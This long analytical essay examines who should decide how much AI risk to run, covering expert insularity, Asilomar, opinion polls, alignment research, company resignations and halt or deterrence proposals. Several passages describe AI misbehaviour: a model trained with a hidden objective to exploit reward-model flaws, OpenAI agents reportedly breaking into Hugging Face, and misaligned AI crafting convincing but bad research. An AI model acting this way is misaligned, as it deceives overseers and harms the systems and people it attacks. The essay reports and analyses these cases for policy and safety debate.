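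*From paperclips to bombs* reports that 56.5 per cent of users of LessWrong, one of the main forums, work in computing, 67.1 per cent are atheists and 63.9 per cent favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. People with that outlook may more readily accept a drastic act that overrides someone's rights in order to save more lives.

Uniformity also makes agreement less informative. Suppose five advisers each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time:

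0.7⁵ + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

If all five learned the subject from the same books and always agree, the figure is still 70 per cent, so a politician who consults all of them learns no more than by consulting one.

Ahmed and colleagues describe how ideas spread, which doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. Most scientific fields have their own jargon, meetings and career ladders, and the study didn't compare AI safety with any of them. The journal *First Monday* published the study in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work, so the critics also belonged to a close-knit group. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that the community has members in many countries and professions. But Frazier defines membership by shared concerns, so he finds variety in members' backgrounds and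 not in what they worry about. Specialists also disagree widely about the probability of disaster and about whether anyone should be building these systems, which is better evidence against uniformity.

The researchers disagree much less about which questions are worth asking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths, by building their own institutions outside the universities. One remedy is the code proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check claims the community now accepts partly on reputation.

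### The biologists at Asilomar

In the 1970s, soon after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, they had to decide who should control this dangerous technology. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume.

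They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and some experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the research proved safer than many had feared. The research has caused no known outbreak.

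This is probably the best precedent for letting specialists lead. They noticed a possible danger before politicians did, stopped their own work, and had rules in place within two years.

Critics at the time objected to how the scientists at Asilomar had made their decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy said that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private", although journalists did attend. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called Asilomar the first time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the altering of human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out much of what worried other people.

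Residents helped decide whether to allow the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for it. In the summer of 1976 the city council asked for a pause, and the city appointed a review board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and a structural engineer. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the work under somewhat stricter safeguards than the national ones, and the council made those safeguards law. These non-specialists learned enough about a difficult subject to reach a sensible decision without panicking.

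The biologists also had advantages that AI specialists lack. Most worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the government could enforce the rules by withholding money. Genetic engineering had little commercial use at the time. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should settle such questions with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, but no one had the power to enforce them.

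### Slow and poorly informed legislatures

Specialists who doubt that the public can decide in time have a good deal of evidence. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act came into force 39 months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, then over that period it grows by a factor of

2^(39 ÷ 7) ≈ 48

Legislators may finish a law after the systems it covers have gone out of use. Scientific institutions can also be slow. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that throws out good evidence because it doesn't meet the rules, and gives the example of Svante Arrhenius. He estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, but governments didn't agree on a climate treaty until 1992.

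Legislators can move quickly when they are frightened. In 2008 the US Treasury asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and Congress passed a law authorizing it within two weeks. Legislators can also leave the details to a regulator, as they do with aircraft, and decide only how much risk is acceptable.

Congress is partly responsible for its members' ignorance. For more than twenty years, its Office of Technology Assessment explained technical subjects to them, but Congress cut off the office's funding in 1995. Others have since offered advice. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. If legislators know little and most of their advisers come from one community, the specialists may end up deciding without anyone having chosen them. Philip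 Ball similarly worries that politics and culture have few resources for criticising technologists' claims.

Because public decision-making is slow, specialists are justified in acting first in some ways. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent, but only as far as the emergency requires, and the patient makes the decisions again after waking up. By the same reasoning, researchers who find something alarming can pause their own company's training run without waiting for a vote. Altman made this point in September, when he said that OpenAI didn't need new legislation before working on safety. A pause puts few outsiders at risk, and the company can reverse it. The same reasoning doesn't cover releasing a superintelligence or destroying other people's chips, which could put many outsiders at risk and be hard to reverse.

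### What the public says it wants

American polls from the autumn of 2026 strongly support the view that the public should decide on some points and complicate it on others. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, wanted more regulation, while 12 per cent wanted less. Support for more regulation was already at 60 per cent in December 2025, so the alarm in September can't explain most of it.

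When Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate AI, independent experts outside government and the industry came first. This supports a role for specialists at universities and nonprofits, but not for those employed by companies. It also complicates the case for letting politicians decide. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people have little confidence in either party to manage the technology. Still, people can trust experts to run a regulator and want elected officials to set its goals. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards, which would still need a law to enforce them.

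People answer questions about superintelligence differently from questions about AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of US voters opposed letting companies build superintelligent systems. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. These findings are compatible, because someone may want better medical software without wanting superintelligence.

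Combining answers can also hide disagreements. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought either that no one should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that no one should ever build it. The first group would allow it under conditions that the second would reject. The institute also campaigns on the subject, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of its respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely.

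All these polls record people's opinions without asking them to study the subject first. The Cambridge board studied its subject for months before reaching a view, and other places have copied the idea on a larger scale. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence and then made recommendations. A similar assembly on superintelligence would be better evidence of what an informed public wants than any of these polls.

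### Handing decisions to AI

One of the clearest majorities, eight in ten American adults, wanted their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In November AI executives began arguing in public over whether people should keep control of AI.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so will lead to deaths. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman also defended human agency. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the handover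 an "extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he said not everyone there welcomes it.

Mills relied on unnamed sources, who can't show how many employees hold this view, and the named critics work for Anthropic's competitors. But the article also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks. He had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward and distribute resources accordingly. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

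Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he doesn't want AI to govern, but that giving it more independence in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks.

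His distinction works well for the car but less well for an AI that distributes a country's resources, which is much of what governments do. Many decisions fall in between, such as who gets a transplant or which prisoners to release. European data protection law already deals with some of these by letting people who object to an automated decision have a human review it. That right would mean little if the reviewers always deferred to the machine because it was usually correct.

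Voters could choose to hand power to an AI themselves, which would answer the objection that a few specialists had imposed the decision on them. But if the AI then ran the army and the economy, later voters might have no way to reverse that choice. Germany's constitution forbids any majority, however large, to abolish democracy, partly because the people who would have to live without it can't vote yet.

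## What researchers and companies propose to do, and whether to stay or leave

Specialists already have to choose what to work on and whom to work for, whoever ends up deciding how much risk to run. Some research how to align powerful AI, and some try to get AI systems to do that research. Others help a cautious company stay at the frontier, hoping its rivals will copy it. In the autumn of 2026, specialists also argued more publicly than before about whether many of them should quit.

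### Alignment research

Alignment researchers want to find out which goals a model learns in training, and to change the bad ones before a model becomes too capable to correct. They can practise by planting a bad goal and seeing whether anyone finds it. In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because its training documents had said that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The team that failed could send the model messages but couldn't examine its parameters or training data.

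The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was no smarter than they were. The strategy assumes that methods developed under those conditions will still work on much more capable systems, and that researchers will finish them in time. The main danger is that a method could pass every test on weaker models and then fail on the first one able to take over. Yudkowsky makes this point about the first critical try.

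Alignment research can also speed up the race. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others showed that people could teach an AI a task by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. They wanted a way to convey goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom.

### Having AI do the research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Such a system could run as thousands of copies and do decades of work in months. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

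The team no longer exists, but some people, including Christiano, still place some hope in the idea. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander suggests asking how hard the alignment problem would be for "10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century", meaning a hundred years of thinking from the copies' perspective. He assumes that major advances will come months apart for about a year before they start to come days apart. If that period lasts only a few weeks, the copies will have much less time to help.

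People also have to be able to tell good research from bad. Suppose AI systems propose 100 alignment methods, of which 10 work, and human reviewers approve all the good ones but also one in ten of the bad ones. The share of approved methods that work is

10 ÷ (10 + 9) ≈ 53 per cent

so almost half of what the company adopts would be useless or worse. Better reviewers would raise that share, but a misaligned AI that designed its bad proposals to look convincing would lower it.

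Even AI systems that do research honestly might not close the gap between safety and capability research. If they make both ten times faster, safety research is no better able to keep up than before. To close the gap, a company has to give alignment a larger share of its AI labour, while its competitors may be using theirs to build the next model.

### Building at the frontier

Amodei joined the field in 2014 and says he soon began to wonder whether anyone should work in it. He decided that how dangerous AI is depends on how people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". Under this strategy, a careful company publishes its safety methods for others to use and attracts good people with its responsible practices, which gives rivals a reason to match them. When candidates accept a job because of one of these practices,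 he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

This would work best if rivals copied Anthropic's caution more than its speed. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence but also accelerates the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it encourages other companies to do both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

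Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. A company can also weaken its standards without ever deciding to, if it relaxes a rule slightly each time a rival gets close. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which gave it new investors to satisfy.

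### From the July petition to the September essay

Employees of the frontier companies had asked for help in slowing down before the alarm in September. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with 1,134 signatures (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The total later passed 1,300. The organisers had verified that the signatories worked in the industry, according to a Chinese report, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (虎嗅网, 2026). The petition warned that AI might soon automate AI research and progress faster than people could control. Because competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, it asked the US government to lead work on tools that could slow everyone, but it did not ask for a halt.

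Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already proposed a US-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. Meta's chief scientist had signed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected the same day that preaching doom and centralising control were more dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, in which 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Many people were evidently uneasy about signing in public, even with their employers' support.

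Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his judgement of OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought their safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

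Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent in this reply and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He wrote that the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. He and Coxon largely agreed about the danger but had drawn opposite conclusions about where to work.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman soon agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had an interest in Anthropic's success because his company rents it a good deal of data-centre capacity, but as a rival he also had an interest in slowing it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case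 for concentrating economic power in Anthropic.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

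He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time could barely act or deceive. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 were worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is plausible, but it will apply again to the models of 2027, which will probably resemble a superintelligence even more closely. It is a reason to think extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, but it doesn't establish how much time would be enough.

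### What had happened by December

The September essay proposes three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order.

| Proposal | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the access its own employees have | METR had staff inside Anthropic and had published one assessment; OpenAI had promised similar access |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies had signed a White House accord that included pledges on outside evaluation; no binding limit on pace existed |
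| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Independent evaluation is the proposal that has advanced furthest. Evaluators are meant to check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR access for this work and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received desks, company computers and access to internal tools.

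Three weeks later METR published its findings on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators explain that they could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. That reason makes sense if speed is the danger, but it would also suit a company that wants to protect itself from competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, though METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

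Amodei compares evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. But a bank can't send its supervisors away or decide what they may tell the public. Gomez's complaint about companies writing their own rules applies here too.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also slowed some of its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It used the time to move people into security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are seldom more than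 a few months apart. No incident forced the delay, so it is better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident would be.

Amodei also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model more capable than any before it, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build more capable ones. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days as an experiment, and might lengthen the wait later. The pledge covers only research that improves capabilities, so Anthropic could use a new model for alignment research immediately.

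Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had already compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe course is to stop. He now thought 85 was a fairer figure. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. The waits would then add up to

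6 × 14 = 84 days

at Anthropic's figure, and to between 360 and 540 days at the one Amodei recommends. Only the longer waits would give alignment researchers anything like the extra year he had asked for in September.

Even 84 days overstates the effect, because the company can keep using its previous model while it waits:

real delay = waiting period × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

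If the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as people working without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays the company's research by only 3.5 days. If the two models make research 2 and 10 times as fast, the delay is about 11 days. The rule is useful because it slows a company most when each model is a great improvement on the last. But it can do little to slow steady progress, and it doesn't slow a rival that hasn't adopted it.

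Amodei wants laws to require such limits, risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The argument over leaving

Coxon's choice appealed to many people who shared his fears, but it worried Scott Alexander. In *Against SURA*, posted on LessWrong in autumn 2026, Alexander argued against a position he named "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He defines it as the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop building frontier AI even if they expect rivals to continue. On this view, employees who take alignment seriously must quit, including those who work on it, and a country that takes alignment seriously must restrict AI whatever China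 does.

Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls plan A, but he thinks it will probably fail. He thinks that in many of the futures where humanity survives, it survives through plan C, his name for everything else. In plan C the companies keep racing, and a great deal depends on whether the people inside the leading ones care about alignment. If everyone who cares has resigned, less worried people will make the decisions. He would therefore campaign for a pause while keeping careful people at those companies in case it never happens.

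Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the opposite presumption, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop and need a "damn good reason" to carry on. He accepts that the world should prepare for plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that each person has to prepare for both outcomes, since some can protest while others stay, and one group's work often helps the other's. Plan C might suffer if every careful person left at once. He thinks a limited number of resignations could improve even plan C by making the public and the companies take the danger more seriously, though he isn't certain.

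They also disagree about whether only consequences matter. Alexander says his opponents rely partly on the belief that racing to superintelligence under present conditions is wrong in itself, whatever good a person hopes to do by taking part. Mowshowitz doesn't generally judge actions by such rules but finds this one persuasive. Someone who holds that belief won't be persuaded by a calculation showing that staying saves lives on average, much as most people would refuse to help with a murder even if a worse accomplice would take their place.

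In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that plan C resembles the plan of people who just want America to win. Supporters of both plans say that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good ones, and that they should therefore build it first. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that his first choice was still a pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the more careful companies. This narrows their disagreement, but a company can't easily prepare to win a race without speeding it up.

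Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of the idea. A frontier company could stop its capability research for a limited time, move those researchers to alignment or to improving existing products, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause around its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. But Irving thinks the company would struggle to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

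Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that precautions take time and money, so the companies most likely to take them need to be far enough ahead of their competitors to do so. If they paused, their competitors would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, the AI company whose founders criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

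### What one departure changes

Suppose a company has 500 people improving its models. One resigns, and the company hires someone 95 per cent as good. It loses

0.05 ÷ 500 = 0.01 per cent

of its research capacity, which no one would notice. Now suppose the person who leaves is one of 30 alignment researchers, and that the replacement is only 80 per cent as good, because few people have the right experience. The company loses about 0.7 per cent of its alignment work. That is still small but proportionally nearly 70 times larger, though the researcher may go on doing similar work at METR or Irving's organisation, Resolution. The case for quitting is therefore better for someone in Coxon's job than for someone in Hubinger's, a distinction that SURA, as Alexander defines it, does not make.

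Both figures leave out the effect of what people say when they resign. Coxon's posts did far more to draw attention to the danger than his absence did to slow Anthropic. But a tenth resignation will probably attract less notice than the first, and Hubinger's reply was news largely because he still worked there. Staying also gives people a say in decisions. If four of a company's ten senior researchers would vote to delay a risky model, they need two more votes for a majority, but if they have resigned, there may be nobody left to propose a delay.

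A whole company's departure could matter much more. Imagine two companies with equal chances of building the first superintelligence. The careful one's system would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20 per cent, and its rival's with a probability of 40 per cent. If both keep racing, the overall risk is

(0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.40) = 30 per cent

If the careful company stops for good and its rival carries on, the risk rises to 40 per cent. But stopping might also persuade governments and the rival to agree on a slowdown that cuts the risk to 10 per cent. Irving's temporary pause would raise the risk less if it failed, because the careful company would resume, though it might have a 40 per cent chance of being first instead of 50.

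| The careful company's choice | Risk if nobody follows | Chance of an agreement needed to make the choice worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 30% | Not applicable |
| Stop for good | 40% | More than 1 in 3 |
| Pause, then resume if nobody follows | 32% | More than 1 in 11 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Irving's version is easier to defend than the one Alexander attacked. The example also depends on the rival being equally reckless with or without a close competitor. If losing that competitor made the rival more careful, and its risk fell from 40 to 30 per cent, the careful company could stop for good without adding any risk, even if no agreement followed. But with several frontier companies in the race, one departure would leave plenty of competitors.

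The answer depends most on how much safer the careful company is. If its system had a 38 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20, stopping for good would be worthwhile if the chance of an agreement were above 1 in 30. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both companies' risks close to 100 per cent, because they think nobody can yet align a superintelligence. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risk very small. Hubinger, who knows Anthropic's alignment work better than almost anyone, says the company has no plan yet for a superintelligence, which makes it hard to assume that a careful company would be much safer.

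## What governments have been asked to do, and how they have answered

A company that stops building frontier AI may just lose its place to a rival, so people who want to slow or stop the race usually turn to governments, which can bind every company in a country at once. But countries compete too, and if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies could catch up and carry on.

### A halt

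In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. The statement goes further than the 2023 statement on extinction by naming a remedy, but it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or how the ban would be enforced.

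Campaigners had drafted treaties before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed version comes from MIRI, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

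| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

Under these limits, no one could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, although people could go on using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the start. To find those already sold, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the banned level in

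10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 62 million seconds ≈ 2 years

About 130 hidden H100 chips, which would fit in one room, could finish a banned training run in three months, and inspectors would probably miss some rooms like that. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025, would be far harder to hide because it would need some 64,000 chips for three months and as much electricity as a small city. Inspections could therefore work fairly well as long as dangerous systems need enormous amounts of computing.

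Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so after two and a half years one chip could do the work of 16. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research ban is still the hardest part of their proposal to verify, since a researcher can work out a new algorithm without a data centre.

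Critics also worry that a state able to track every chip and question every researcher could abuse those powers. MIRI's researchers reply that the current path is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply should somewhat persuade people who think alignment is solvable, but it is weaker if MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence.

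Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. A coalition enforcing a halt would therefore put pressure on countries that refused to join, starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt their projects. A halt would ultimately depend on some countries being willing to use force against others.

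The draft may also be getting out of date. It controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, and its designers warn that this would not be enough once models could do much of AI research themselves. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 suggest that models were getting closer to that point.

### What waiting costs

A halt would also postpone whatever good a superintelligence might do. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, makes the most thorough case for taking this delay into account. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building a superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will die of the disease.

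Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let medicine keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people now alive a longer expected life when

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

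People can also wait for safer methods. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research moves fast, and nearly useless if it moves very slowly. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

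On Bostrom's figures, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if a superintelligence would have prevented every death that year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. A five-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 4 points. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger can accept Bostrom's way of counting and still favour a delay.

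Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out people who are not yet born. He notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future generations. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, replied that he finds arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think governments will never trust each other enough for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They start from two reasons a country has to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either danger gives the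 country reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

It could do so in stages. Spies would watch the rival's data centres. If a project looked dangerous, hackers could quietly spoil its training runs, and if that failed, the country could threaten to bomb the data centres. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would openly try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

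The arrangement needs neither trust nor a signed agreement, but it could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but points out it would probably slow AI without permanently halting it. Deterrence could also become very unstable if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers, because only the threat of missiles would remain.

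Countries would also struggle to know when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one from outside. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would know far less. A false alarm could lead one country to bomb another over a harmless training run.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on which actions would bring which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. These steps would help, but two governments willing to open their data centres to each other would already have achieved one of the hardest parts of a treaty.

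### Licences and resilience

Licensing requires less of other countries. A regulator would set a standard, outside experts or government staff would test each new model, and the company couldn't release it without approval, much as a drug company can't sell a medicine until the regulator has reviewed its trial results. Foreign companies would also have to comply to sell in a market that required licences.

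Testing before release protects the public from products, but a model can do damage before it is released. Such a test would have come too late for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The obvious fix is to require testing before a company uses a model internally, but deciding what counts as passing is harder. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a very capable AI. A supporter of licensing can answer that the company should have to prove its model safe, and that the regulator should refuse a licence if it can't. Licensing would then amount to a halt if the regulator insisted on proof that nobody could supply, though it might be little more than paperwork if the regulator accepted weak evidence.

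Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a tool under human control, prefer resilience. They would put more effort into fixing software, reporting accidents and preparing for attacks, and they argue that restricting AI to a few approved companies would leave society relying on those companies never to fail. Resilience works without China's help. It also helps against human attackers, so it would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

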